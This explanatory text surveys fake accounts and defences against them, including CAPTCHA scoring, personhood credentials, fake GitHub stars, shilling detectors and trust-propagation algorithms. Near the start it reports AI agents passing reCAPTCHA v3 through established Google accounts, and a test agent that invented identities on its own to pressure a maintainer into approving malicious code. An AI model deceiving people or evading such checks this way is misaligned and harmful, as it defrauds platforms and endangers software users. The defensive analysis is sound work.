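Many sites have already moved away from puzzles. Ousat and colleagues found one of four major bot defences on 35,786 websites, and about two-thirds of those used reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle. It gives each session a score between 0 and 1 based on signals such as behaviour and browser history, and by default accepts sessions that score at least 0.5. The solving services passed it only 23 per cent of the time on average, but even at $5 per thousand attempts, an attacker pays only about $22 per thousand successes. More worryingly, AI agents that failed in a bare browser passed in one signed in to an established Google account, and different agents could use the same account without any measurable extra cost per attempt. Passing therefore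 did not establish that a person was using the account. In the formula, the barrier has moved from *e* back to *a*, which the attacker can spread over many actions.

Once registered, a fake account has to pass as a real person. The University of Cambridge cites a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations, and Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the university's study, says that one sophisticated bot can run a campaign through hundreds of accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test agent that invented several identities without being instructed to deceive anyone. It used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Different names and writing styles are therefore weak evidence that endorsements come from different people.

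### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood limits how many accounts one person can hold, however much they are willing to pay. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes one version. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already hold a credential, and then certifies a secret stored on the applicant's device. In a typical design, the device combines this secret with a website's name to produce a pseudonym, and attaches a cryptographic proof that the pseudonym is backed by a valid credential. The proof reveals neither the secret nor the holder's name.

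A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given site, so the site can limit each person to one account and keep out people it has banned. The person's pseudonym is different on another site, and the two sites cannot link the pseudonyms even if they compare records. The issuer cannot see where people use their credentials. Such a system would provide the outside authority that Douceur argued is necessary, without requiring people to show their passports to every website.

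Enrolment raises privacy objections because the issuer has to remember something about everyone who has applied in order to refuse second applications. Where official documents are unreliable, the issuer may need biometrics. World, a company formerly called Worldcoin, scans people's irises for this purpose, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data there. Despite the cryptography, websites can still connect a person's pseudonyms through email addresses, payment details or browser settings. If many sites required a credential, an issuer could also shut a person out of much of the internet by refusing or revoking one. Having several issuers reduces each one's power, but a person who enrols with three of them may be able to open three accounts.

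A credential also cannot show that its holder's endorsements are sincere. Five hundred people who rent out their credentials, or click as instructed for a fee, pass every check. In the network that Amazon described, real customers gave five-star reviews in return for refunds. On the code-sharing site GitHub, some users belong to exchanges where they star one another's projects, and in 2021 the database company OceanBase offered gifts for stars. Proof of personhood still makes such campaigns harder, because the organiser has to recruit a different person for each endorsement. Participants may also ask to be paid for the risk of being banned, since they could not return under a new name.

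Paying for reviews also carries some legal risk. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 prohibits businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product. It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative, and buying or selling fake followers and similar signs of social media influence for commercial purposes. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In December 2025, the commission sent ten companies warning letters, which impose no fine.

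### Accounts that act in lockstep

Sellers of endorsements save money by reusing accounts across customers, so the same group of accounts endorses many unrelated tools. The 500 newsletter readers in the earlier example may all star one tool within a day, but they are unlikely to all star a series of unrelated tools. Lockstep detection therefore looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly endorse the same items within the same short periods.

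*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) presents StarScout, a tool that uses this method. Programmers star a repository (a project's page and files) to show appreciation or bookmark it. StarScout analyzed a public archive of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024.

It treats the archive as a network in which each star is a dated link between an account and a repository. A suspicious group has at least *n* accounts and at least *m* repositories (a different *m* from the one in the cost formula), and each repository must have received stars from at least ρ*n* of the accounts within a window of length Δ*t*. The researchers chose *n* = 50, *m* = 10, Δ*t* = 30 days and ρ = 0.5, so each repository needs stars from at least 25 of the accounts within some period of 30 days. The periods can differ between repositories, since a seller's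 customers order at different times. Setting ρ below 1 allows for a seller who sends only some of the accounts to each customer.

Finding the largest set of accounts that all endorsed the same items is a problem with no known fast solution, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook developed to catch fake likes. CopyCatch starts with a repository and collects the accounts that starred it within a chosen time window. It then looks for other repositories that those accounts also starred together, adjusts the windows and the group, and repeats this while the group keeps growing. Groups that reach the minimum size count as suspicious. The method can miss groups because it improves each one step by step and never compares all the possibilities. StarScout ran it on overlapping six-month periods to avoid missing campaigns that crossed from one period into the next.

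This test misses disposable accounts, since an account that stars one repository never appears in a pattern across ten. StarScout catches them with a low-activity test, which looks for accounts that gave a single star and did at most one other thing, in the same repository on the same day. A real person may well open an account, star a friend's project and never come back, so the tool ignores these accounts unless a repository has at least 50 suspected fake stars. The researchers chose 50 because sellers often require orders of at least that many.

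The two tests found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, 4.93 million from lockstep groups and 1.06 million from low-activity accounts. Some went to popular projects that had probably not bought any, and He and colleagues infer that fake accounts star such projects to look normal. They therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up more than half the stars in some month, numbered more than 50 in that month, and exceeded 10 per cent of all stars the repository had ever received. This left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. Campaigns surged in 2024. That July, StarScout linked one in six repositories that received at least 50 stars to a campaign.

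### How far to trust the six million

Nobody has a list of all the fake stars on GitHub, so He and colleagues checked their results indirectly. To estimate how much StarScout misses, they tested it on a known malware operation with 847 repositories and 15,672 accounts. StarScout found 81 per cent of the repositories and 76 per cent of the accounts. It may do worse on stars from exchanges or gifts, where the accounts belong to real people who also use GitHub normally. The researchers did not buy stars for a test project because that would have funded the sellers.

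Later deletions by GitHub or its users provide a check on how often StarScout flags the wrong repositories and accounts. About 90 per cent of the campaign repositories had been deleted, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample. For accounts, the rates were 57 per cent and 3.5 per cent. Before the filtering, only 14 per cent of the repositories flagged for low activity had been deleted, which suggests that the low-activity test makes many mistakes on its own. The deletion rates show that StarScout mostly finds repositories that GitHub or their owners had reason to remove, but not that every removed repository bought stars, since GitHub also deletes malware and pirated software.

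Most of the deleted repositories had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. From these names and similar pages still online, the researchers infer that the repositories were mainly meant to trick people into installing malware. Of the surviving campaign repositories they classified, 23 per cent were spam or malware. The largest group that looked legitimate was AI software, at 17 per cent, much of it research code and start-up products. Only 78 of the 18,617 campaign repositories reached GitHub's trending page, and 229 were linked to packages in software registries. Most of those packages were not used by any other open-source package.

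He et al. also tested whether fake stars attract real ones by comparing each repository's new real stars in a month with its real and fake stars in earlier months. A 1 per cent rise in fake stars was associated with 0.07 per cent more real stars the next month and 0.03 per cent more the month after. From then on the association was slightly negative. The association for real stars was about five times as large in the following month and stayed positive. Any promotional benefit of fake stars therefore lasted less than two months.

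This is a correlation, and the researchers suggest that inexperienced maintainers may both buy stars and run projects that few people want. Even so, it gives a start-up that wants lasting adoption little reason to buy stars. Someone distributing malware does not need lasting adoption, and 84 per cent of the campaign repositories were active for less than ten days. The comparison also used figures from up to three months earlier, so such short-lived repositories can have contributed little to it.

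### Profiles that do not make sense

Lockstep detection depends on accounts acting at around the same time. Shilling detectors, which look for fake profiles in recommender systems, can also examine what each account chose. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *SemanticShield* that most of these detectors compare patterns of behaviour and ignore what the items are. A reader who clicks on articles about tax law, baby food and Korean football within an hour may have an ordinary number of clicks but an odd history.

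Their detector works in two stages. The first selects suspects using calculations that need little computing power. It compresses each user's history into a short list of numbers and flags anyone whose list is very close to another user's, since fake accounts generated by the same method tend to be similar. It also flags users whose histories contain an unusually high share of unpopular items, because attackers often promote products that few others choose. Anyone flagged by either check becomes a suspect, and the system accepts everyone else as genuine.

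In the second stage, a language model reads the titles and descriptions of the items in each suspect's history and judges whether a real person might have chosen them. Li and colleagues first used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large general model. They then trained SemanticShield, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, on labelled examples. The training rewarded right answers and penalised accepting a fake user more than rejecting a genuine one.

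SemanticShield was tested on film ratings, news reading and clothing purchases, with fake users added equal to 1 per cent of the genuine ones. Across six kinds of attack, it caught an average of 99.4 to 100 per cent of the fakes, depending on the dataset, and wrongly flagged 0.07 to 0.51 per cent of genuine users. DGA-MFCA, an older detector that looks for collusion, caught 59 to 81 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 8 to 17 per cent of genuine users. SemanticShield also caught at least 96.7 per cent of the fakes from two attacks left out of its training.

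None of these attacks was designed to make a profile's choices fit together in the way the language model checks. The invented shoppers of Gu and colleagues, who rated items in character, would probably be harder for SemanticShield to detect. If they also chose varied and reasonably popular items, some would never reach its second stage.

### A 1 per cent error rate on a large platform

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of honest accounts it flags. People easily confuse this with the share of flagged accounts that are honest, which can be far higher when fakes are rare. The GitHub archive covers 63.9 million users. Suppose the 301,000 accounts that StarScout linked to campaigns are the only fakes, which leaves about 63.6 million honest users. A detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would flag 636,000 of them. Even if it also caught every fake, 68 per cent of the accounts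 it flagged would be honest.

In general, if a fraction π of accounts is fake, and the detector flags a fraction *d* of the fakes and *f* of the honest accounts, the share of flagged accounts that are honest is (1 − π)*f*/[(1 − π)*f* + π*d*]. In this example, π is about 0.005, *d* is 1 and *f* is 0.01. Reducing *f* to 0.001 lowers the honest share to 17 per cent.

Even with SemanticShield's low error rates, many of the users it flags would be genuine if fakes are rare. At its error rates on the clothing data, among 10,000 genuine users and 100 fakes, it would flag about 51 genuine users and nearly all the fakes, so a third of the flagged users would be genuine. With ten fakes instead of 100, five in six would be genuine. With 100 fakes, DGA-MFCA would flag 765 genuine users and 65 fakes.

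Requiring a second, unrelated sign of fraud greatly reduces the number of honest accounts wrongly flagged. If two tests each wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest accounts, and their errors are independent, only one honest account in 10,000 will fail both, or about 6,400 on GitHub. In practice the errors often have a common cause. For example, loyal readers of one newsletter may star the same tools in the same weeks, and so fail tests for both similar tastes and similar timing.

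A platform's response to a flag matters as much as the number of flags it raises. An honest user loses almost nothing if their star silently stops counting, but may lose years of work if their account is removed. Even if 99 per cent of the repositories StarScout identified had bought stars, He and colleagues estimate, about 180 would be wrongly accused. They therefore did not report repositories to GitHub for suspicious stars alone, and say disciplinary action would usually require private evidence such as IP addresses. Their tool is better suited to deciding which stars to ignore and which repositories to scan for malware.

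### What evasion costs

Sellers change their behaviour once they learn what a platform looks for. He and colleagues cite research showing that sellers of Facebook likes evaded detectors designed to find bursts of fake likes. Fake accounts on GitHub already resemble real ones in some ways. Those in lockstep groups stayed active for about as long as ordinary users' accounts, and about 15 per cent of the accounts in campaigns also created repositories and uploaded code, some of it apparently only to make the accounts look real.

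To avoid lockstep detection, a seller of fake stars mostly has to give up the savings from reusing accounts. Suppose an account costs $1 to set up, and the seller has 200 customers who each want 100 stars. If the seller uses the same 100 accounts for every customer, the accounts cost $100 for 20,000 stars, or half a cent per star. If the platform catches any group of accounts that serves ten customers, the seller has to replace all 100 accounts after every nine customers to avoid being caught. That takes 23 sets of accounts and costs $2,300, or 11.5 cents per star, so the detector makes each star 23 times as expensive even if it never catches a group.

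The seller could also deliver more slowly. If one group of accounts had to stay under 25 stars in 30 days, an order of 100 would take more than four months, and by then any benefit from the first stars would be over. Dividing the order among several groups restores the speed but requires more accounts. One malware distributor instead kept a repository looking like a machine-learning project for six months before adding the malicious link. About a year later, 175 of the repository's 197 suspected fake stars were still there.

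In July 2024, sellers advertised GitHub stars for between $0.10 and about $2 each. One of the cheapest sellers, at $0.12, promised immediate delivery, which suggests that GitHub's defences had not yet forced sellers to slow down or pay for better accounts. Language models can also write plausible histories for many accounts, so a history that once took a person time to build is becoming weaker evidence that an account is honest. Requiring a phone number, a deposit or months of waiting still forces an attacker to spend money or time on each account.

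A platform can slow the attackers' learning by silently ignoring fake endorsements, because attackers whose account is closed know at once that something gave it away. But an adaptive attack, like the one Nguyen and colleagues built, can still detect the change and slow down. Honest users also don't know to appeal when a platform silently discards their endorsements, whereas the framed seller described earlier could at least see that Amazon had suspended him.

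## Trust scores that spread from trusted accounts

Trust propagation counts an account's endorsements only to the extent that trusted accounts have vouched for that account, directly or through a chain of others. A detector, by contrast, gives full credit to any endorsement that shows no known sign of fraud, so attackers who avoid those signs go unpenalized. Douceur's argument ruled out the simplest form of trust propagation, in which accepted accounts can vouch for any number of newcomers. Each account therefore gets a limited amount of trust to divide among the accounts it endorses.

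### The random walk behind PageRank

The idea grew out of PageRank, the method Google's founders developed to rank web pages. PageRank models a person who usually follows a random link from the current page but sometimes jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's score is the share of time the person spends there in the long run.

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score of a page *p* as

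*r*(*p*) = α Σ *r*(*q*)/ω(*q*) + (1 − α)/*N*

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, ω(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, and *N* is the number of pages. The chance of following a link, α, is usually 0.85. A page with a score of 0.002 and ten links passes 0.85 × 0.0002, or 0.00017, to each page it links to. A link therefore counts for more when it comes from a page with a high score and few links.

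PageRank is easier to manipulate than it looked. A spammer's own pages have little standing to pass on, but the second term gives every page a small score, (1 − α)/*N*, even if nobody links to it. A spammer who creates a million pages collects that amount a million times and can direct most of it to one target.

### Restarting only at seeds

The remedy is to change where the random jumps land. In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed sending them only to seeds, which are accounts trusted in advance. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, whose members download files from one another and sometimes receive fakes. TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues published a year later, does the same for websites. Both use the update

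**t** = (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ**t** + *a***p**

Here **t** is the list of trust scores, which add up to 1. Entry *c*ᵢⱼ of the matrix *C* is the share of account *i*'s endorsements that goes to account *j*. *C*ᵀ is *C* with its rows and columns swapped, so multiplying by it adds up the trust each account receives from others. The chance of a restart is *a*, equal to 1 − α in the PageRank formula, and **p** lists the chances that a restart lands on each account. For a single account *j*, the update is *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *ap*ⱼ.

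If every *p*ⱼ is 1/*N*, this is PageRank. If *p*ⱼ is 1/*k* for each of *k* seeds and zero for everyone else, all trust originates at the seeds. The computer starts with **t** = **p** and repeats the update until the scores settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 members.

The two systems fill in *C* differently. In TrustRank, a website splits its endorsement equally among the sites it links to. In EigenTrust, each member rates every other member by subtracting the number of bad downloads it got from them from the number of good ones. It then replaces negative ratings with zero and divides each rating by the sum of its ratings. Without the division, a dishonest member could give its friends arbitrarily large ratings.

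Trust weakens with distance, because each link passes on only a fraction 1 − *a*. Gyöngyi and colleagues justify this by observing that good web pages seldom link to bad ones, but the chance of reaching a bad page grows with each link.

### How much a ring of fake accounts can collect

Suppose an attacker runs *n* of the *N* accounts in a system, and each fake account endorses only the next one in a closed ring. A random walker that enters the ring can leave only by restarting. One honest account, with trust *h*, gives a share *w* of its endorsements to the ring. That link is an attack edge, meaning a link from an honest account to one the attacker controls.

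Let *S* be the ring's total trust. At each update the ring keeps (1 − *a*)*S* of what it had and gains (1 − *a*)*hw* from the honest endorser. If restarts land anywhere with equal probability, a fraction *n*/*N* of them also land in the ring. Therefore

*S* = (1 − *a*)*S* + (1 − *a*)*hw* + *an*/*N*

Moving the first term to the left gives *aS* = (1 − *a*)*hw* + *an*/*N*, and dividing by *a* gives

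*S* = ((1 − *a*)/*a*)*hw* + *n*/*N*

The second term grows with the number of fakes. When restarts go only to seeds and no seed is in the ring, that term is zero and *S* = ((1 − *a*)/*a*)*hw*. At *a* = 0.15, the multiplier is 0.85/0.15, or 5.67.

If one of a site's 9,900 honest accounts has trust 0.001 and gives the ring one of its 20 endorsements, *hw* is 0.00005 and the first term is 0.00028, or 0.03 per cent of all trust. The table keeps *h* fixed for simplicity.

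| Fake accounts | Ring's share with uniform restarts | Ring's share with restarts at seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.03% | 0.03% |
| 1,100 | 10.03% | 0.03% |
| 9,900 | 50.03% | 0.03% |

With seeds, the attacker's manipulation cost depends on how hard it is to persuade or trick honest users into endorsing fake accounts, rather than on the price of accounts. Each new attack edge adds its own *hw*. The change is a real improvement on the many platforms where verifying an account costs about ten cents.

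Colluding still raises trust scores, though. A walker who enters the ring stays for 1/*a* steps on average, or 6.67, whereas one who reaches an honest account soon moves on to others. A single target gains most with only one fake helper. If the two endorse only each other, the target's trust rises from 0.85*hw* to 0.85*hw*/(1 − 0.85²), or 3.06*hw*. Adding accounts to the ring shrinks the gain, and a ring of ten leaves the target with 1.06*hw*.

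An operator can reduce the gain by restarting more often. At *a* = 0.5, the ring's multiplier falls to 1. But an honest account four links from a seed then receives only a sixteenth of the trust sent towards it, instead of about half, so the operator would learn little from the scores about accounts far from the seeds.

### Why some starting point is necessary

The problem extends beyond uniform restarts. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function is proof against Sybil accounts. A function is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves their reputations unchanged, as the computer scientist Jonathan Traupman explains. Its scores therefore depend only on who endorses whom.

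A copying attack makes the result plausible. The attacker opens one fake account for every account in the network and has the fakes endorse one another in exactly the same pattern as the originals. The copy of the most trusted account then has the same position in the combined network as the original. A symmetric function must give the two the same score, so the attacker owns an account that ties for first place without any endorsement from an honest user. A function that gives every account the same score avoids this problem but is useless for ranking.

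To break the tie, an operator needs information that the endorsements do not contain. The operator can use a list of seeds, or make each user the only seed for the scores that user sees, in which case different users see different scores for the same account. A single public ranking requires somebody to choose the seeds. Douceur's argument also led to an outside authority, but that authority had to establish that all accounts belonged to different people, whereas whoever chooses the seeds has to vouch for only a few accounts.

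Starting from trusted accounts doesn't give full protection. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, note that Cheng and Friedman proved only certain asymmetric functions Sybil-proof, and they propose stronger requirements. The seeded random walk fails the strict test, since the target in the example above more than tripled its trust with one fake helper. It still gives some protection, because the gain stays proportional to the trust that honest accounts supply.

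### What the first tests found

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations with about a hundred members, three of them seeds. In one test, 40 per cent of members uploaded only fake files and endorsed one another in a chain. About 87 per cent of downloads were fake when members chose sources at random, compared with about 10 per cent under EigenTrust. Much of that 10 per cent was due to honest members' mistakes, which the simulation set at 5 per cent. Without seeds, the same collusion greatly raised the attackers' scores, as the ring formula predicts.

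Attackers did better when they uploaded genuine files half the time, and 28 per cent of downloads were then fake. Splitting the work was more efficient still. Some attackers uploaded only genuine files, so honest members trusted them and had no reason to complain, and they passed that trust to partners who uploaded only fakes. For 500 genuine uploads, this team caused about 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as attackers who each mixed good and bad files. Kamvar and colleagues also concede that EigenTrust does not stop a member who sends a virus once in every hundred requests, which matters more for a software registry than for a network that trades songs.

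These simulations assumed the scores were correct. EigenTrust has members calculate one another's scores and settles disagreements by majority vote, so a group with more than 40 per cent of the network could falsify scores. A platform that calculates the scores itself avoids this problem.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million websites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5 per cent of the total score, and then sorted them by TrustRank into groups with the same numbers of sites. They judged a sample of 1,000 sites by hand; 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. Almost 20 per cent of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups had virtually none. Spam sites from that second PageRank group ranked an average of seven groups lower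 under TrustRank.

Further down the ranking, TrustRank separated good sites from bad ones less well. Across the top ten groups, 86 per cent of the sampled sites were good, compared with 82 per cent of the whole sample. Gyöngyi, who helped design the method and had learned to recognise spam by watching search-engine staff, judged the sites alone. The spammers of 2003 had built their sites to beat PageRank, so the test could not measure how they would have responded to a search engine that used TrustRank.

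### A cap on each person's influence

In EigenTrust, an account that many others endorse can accumulate a large share of all trust, and if it turns dishonest, it can pass on a correspondingly large amount. Tournesol, an open-source platform where people compare YouTube videos to decide which ones deserve wide recommendation, sets a limit. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, describe the platform's scoring software, whose first step is a trust calculation named LipschiTrust. Its seeds are users with an email address at an approved domain, and any user can vouch for any other. The scores satisfy

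**T** = min{**P** + β*V*ᵀ**T**, 1}

Each user's trust now runs from 0 to 1 and is no longer a share of a fixed total. **P** is 1 for seeds and 0 for everyone else. The matrix *V* holds the vouches, and β, which Tournesol sets at 0.8, is the fraction of trust that remains after each step. The minimum applies to each user separately, so nobody can become more trusted than a seed.

If user *u* vouches for *k* people, each vouch has weight 1/(5 + *k*). The 5 represents an imaginary recipient who always receives as much as five real ones and passes nothing on. It is meant to keep users from rationing their vouches. If a fully trusted user divided 0.8 among only the people they vouched for, the first person's share would fall from 0.8 to 0.16 when the user added four more. With the imaginary recipient, it falls only from 0.8/6, or 0.13, to 0.8/10, or 0.08. The drawback is that the first vouch starts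 out worth much less.

Hoang and colleagues prove that removing all of one user's vouches changes all users' combined trust by at most β/(1 − β) times that user's trust without them. At β = 0.8, the user's vouches pass on at most 0.8 of the user's trust, the recipients pass on at most 0.64 of it, their recipients at most 0.512, and so on, in a geometric series that adds up to 4. The ring's multiplier of 5.67 comes from the same series with 0.85 in place of 0.8.

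LipschiTrust caps each user's trust at 1, so no user can add more than 4 units of trust to the rest of the system, however many people vouch for that user. If a dishonest seed vouches for 1,000 fake accounts that all vouch for one another, they receive about 3.9 units in total, or 0.0039 each. If the fakes instead formed a ring, with each vouching only for the next, most of the trust would go to the imaginary recipients.

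### Choosing seeds, and losing one

The ring formula assumed that none of the seeds worked for the attacker. Kamvar and colleagues suggested choosing very few seeds, such as the network's designers, and left better methods to later research. Gyöngyi and colleagues needed seeds whose links led to as much of the web as possible. They ran PageRank backwards, so that a site scored highly if it linked to many sites that linked to many others. They then examined the 25,000 highest-scoring sites.

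Many of these were spam. Spammers had copied the Open Directory, a large public catalogue of websites, and the copies had the same huge number of links as the original. The researchers therefore discarded every site that the major web directories did not list, which left about 7,900. They checked the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178. They chose only sites with an identifiable organisation in charge, such as a government body, university or company, because these were less likely to deteriorate later.

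Suppose an attacker buys one of *k* equal seeds and has it endorse only fakes, which endorse only the seed and one another. This closed group receives a fraction 1/*k* of all restarts. If no honest accounts endorse it, its share of all trust satisfies *S* = (1 − *a*)*S* + *a*/*k*, so *S* = 1/*k*. Any honest endorsements add to that share. The attacker therefore controls at least a third of all trust if there are three seeds, and at least 0.56 per cent if there are 178. On a web of 31 million sites, even 0.56 per cent equals the combined trust of 174,000 average sites.

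Adding seeds does not reduce the expected loss. Suppose there are *k* seeds, each holding 1/*k* of the initial trust and each corrupt with probability *q*. On average *kq* of them are corrupt, so the attacker's expected share is *q* regardless of *k*. More seeds make a large loss less likely but a small one more likely. If the operator checks the additional seeds less carefully than the first, *q* rises for those seeds and so does the expected loss.

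An attacker can also deceive a seed without buying it. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe "honey pots", sites that offer something useful, such as copies of technical manuals, but hide links to spam. Spammers also post links on the message boards of respectable sites. If one of a seed's 50 links leads into a closed ring, and the seed has only the trust it gets from restarts, then *h* is 0.15/178 and *w* is 1/50. The ring receives about 0.0001 of all trust, as much as 3,000 average sites. A careless link from a seed is far more valuable to an attacker than one from an ordinary site, so spammers have good reason to identify the seeds. EigenTrust allows seeds to stay anonymous, and in its simulations they rarely had the highest scores, which makes them harder to guess.

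Tournesol's seeds have a different weakness. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) explains that the platform approves email domains where outsiders cannot easily create many addresses, such as the World Health Organization's, and excludes public email providers. The paper acknowledges that somebody might hack an approved domain. The intruder could then create a thousand addresses and register each as a seed with full trust. LipschiTrust's limit of 4 applies to each user and would not prevent this, so the operator would have to notice the surge and remove the domain from the list.

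### Newcomers and isolated groups

An account has no trust unless a chain of endorsements connects it to a seed. This rule helps against fakes, but it also gives no trust to honest people whom nobody has yet endorsed. In the TrustRank study, 13.2 million sites, more than a third of the total, had no incoming links. All of them scored zero unless they were seeds, so TrustRank could not separate the good ones from the bad. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this acceptable because such sites already ranked low in search results.

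Honest groups with few outside contacts also get little trust. If 500 real members of a small community endorse only one another and have a single link from outside, their combined trust is ((1 − *a*)/*a*)*hw*, the same as a ring of fakes would get. A low score therefore shows that an account is poorly connected to the seeds, which is weak evidence that it is fake. Which honest groups score low depends on the choice of seeds. Gyöngyi could not classify 43 sites in his evaluation sample, mainly East Asian ones without an English translation. A reviewer who can't read a site can't approve it as a seed either, and sites in the same language tend to link to one another.

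EigenTrust directs 10 per cent of downloads to members with no trust, so that newcomers have a chance to earn some. This also stops established members from getting all the traffic. In simulations where members always chose the most trusted source, one source eventually handled nearly every request it could answer. But anyone who can create accounts can compete for the reserved 10 per cent. An attacker with thousands of new identities would take most of it, upload fakes, and discard each identity after use, and honest newcomers would hardly ever be chosen. To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues proposed requiring a CAPTCHA at registration, but solving one now costs an attacker at most half a cent.

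Tournesol gives untrusted users a small vote but caps the total weight they can add. For each video, the software sets a minimum vote per user so that the extra weight this creates is at most 2 plus a tenth of the combined trust of everyone who judged the video. If 20 fully trusted users and 100 users with no trust judge a video, the cap is 4 and each untrusted user gets 0.04 of a vote. An attacker who adds 900 fake accounts cannot raise the extra weight above 4, but each honest newcomer's vote falls to 0.004 and the attacker controls nine-tenths of the extra weight.

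The rule protects obscure videos less well. If only one trusted user has judged a video, the allowance is 2.1, and no vote can exceed 1. Two new accounts that judged the video publicly would each get a full vote and could outvote the trusted user two to one. Promotion attacks often target items that few people have judged.

A reputation system can treat separate communities more fairly by not requiring them to agree on whom to trust. Paul Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) proposes a protocol for users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. It limits the damage that each malicious or incompetent user can do, and the guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes. The protocol suits these individual decisions better than it suits a public chart, where everyone sees the same order.

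### Can distrust spread too?

The trust propagation described so far uses only positive ratings. Because EigenTrust replaces negative ratings with zero, it treats a member who has cheated someone ten times the same as a stranger. Distrust could also spread along the links, but the effect depends on the direction in which it spreads.

If distrust flowed forwards, from a bad account to the accounts it endorses, an attacker could frame a competitor by having known fakes endorse it. Bystanders would also be harmed, because spam sites often link to good ones, sometimes to make a honey pot look useful, as Gyöngyi and colleagues observed. Distrust would have to flow backwards, to the accounts that endorsed the bad one. This makes attack edges harder to obtain, because an honest account that sells endorsements would lose its own standing. But it also punishes people who linked to a honey pot in good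 faith, and the risk of punishment gives people a reason not to vouch for newcomers at all.

An operator can guard against false complaints by first computing trust from praise alone, then weighting each complaint by the trust of the account that made it. Complaints from accounts without trust then have no effect. Attackers who earned trust by good behaviour, like the well-behaved partners in the EigenTrust simulations, could still make false complaints against a rival.

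Kamvar and colleagues offer a more limited alternative. Each member can choose sources by a mixture of the global score **t** and their own ratings **c**, calculated as *d***t** + (1 − *d*)**c**, where *d* is between 0 and 1. A member who gets bad files from a popular source is then less likely to use it again. This complaint doesn't affect anyone else's choices, so an attacker gains nothing by forging it, but other members also get no warning about the source.

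## Limits on how much trust can reach fake accounts

Under a seeded random walk, an attacker who fools a seed can collect a lot of trust. Another family of methods limits how much trust each link can carry. Fake accounts can share the trust that reaches them through links from honest accounts, but they cannot increase the total.

### Maximum flow and minimum cut

Suppose a seed vouches for Ana and Ben, who both vouch for Cleo. An attacker with 1,000 fake accounts has persuaded Ana to vouch for one of them and Cleo to vouch for another. Each link has a capacity, the most trust it can carry.

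| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Seed to Ana | 5 |
| Seed to Ben | 4 |
| Ana to Cleo | 3 |
| Ben to Cleo | 2 |
| Ana to a fake (attack edge) | 2 |
| Cleo to a fake (attack edge) | 1 |
| Fake to fake | Unlimited |

A flow sends trust from the seed along these links. It can't exceed any link's capacity, and an account in the middle passes on exactly what it receives. The most that can reach Cleo is 5 units, 3 through Ana and 2 through Ben. A cut is a set of links whose removal separates the seed from the target. The two links into Cleo form a cut with a capacity of 3 + 2 = 5. Every unit has to cross every cut, so no flow can exceed the capacity of the smallest cut. Ford and Fulkerson proved in 1956 that the largest flow always equals that capacity.

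The two attack edges into the group of fakes form a cut with a capacity of 2 + 1 = 3. The seed can fill both edges, so the fakes receive 3 units in total, whether there are two of them or a million.

This holds only if the operator computes the flow to all the fakes at once. If it measures the flow to one account at a time, every fake can draw on both attack edges and score 3, for a total of 3,000. Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, worked out the best protection possible when a system judges each account separately. Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, explains why that protection is weak. If four endorsements are enough for some honest account, an attacker who takes over those four endorsers can have them endorse a fake instead. The system cannot distinguish the fake from the honest account, and the attacker can repeat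 this for any number of fakes.

### Raising one's own score and lowering someone else's

Besides their impossibility result, Cheng and Friedman proved that some rules with a fixed starting point are safe. Under maximum flow, people can't raise their own scores by opening fake accounts, because all the trust must still cross the same attack edges. A stricter requirement is that people can't use fakes to overtake an account that ranks above them. Maximum flow doesn't meet this requirement, but a rule that scores each account by its single best chain of endorsements can. In the example, a chain's value is the smallest capacity along it.

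| Account | Maximum flow | Maximum flow after Ben stops vouching for Cleo | Best single chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cleo | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Each fake | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Under maximum flow, Cleo outranks Ben until he withdraws his endorsement of her and her score drops to 3. If that would look suspicious, he can get the same effect by moving the endorsement to a fake account that nobody else trusts. Under the best-chain rule, a chain through Ben is never worth more than Ben's own score, so anyone who outranks him must have a better chain that avoids him, which he can't damage.

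The best-chain rule ignores all support outside the best chain, so one endorsement counts as much as a hundred equally strong ones. Neither rule limits how many fakes can have a respectable score. Tran, Min and colleagues (2009), in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, point out that the fakes then score almost as well as the attacker's main account and can together cast many votes. A site that counts votes or admits members has to limit the total trust the fakes receive.

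### Limiting how many fakes get in

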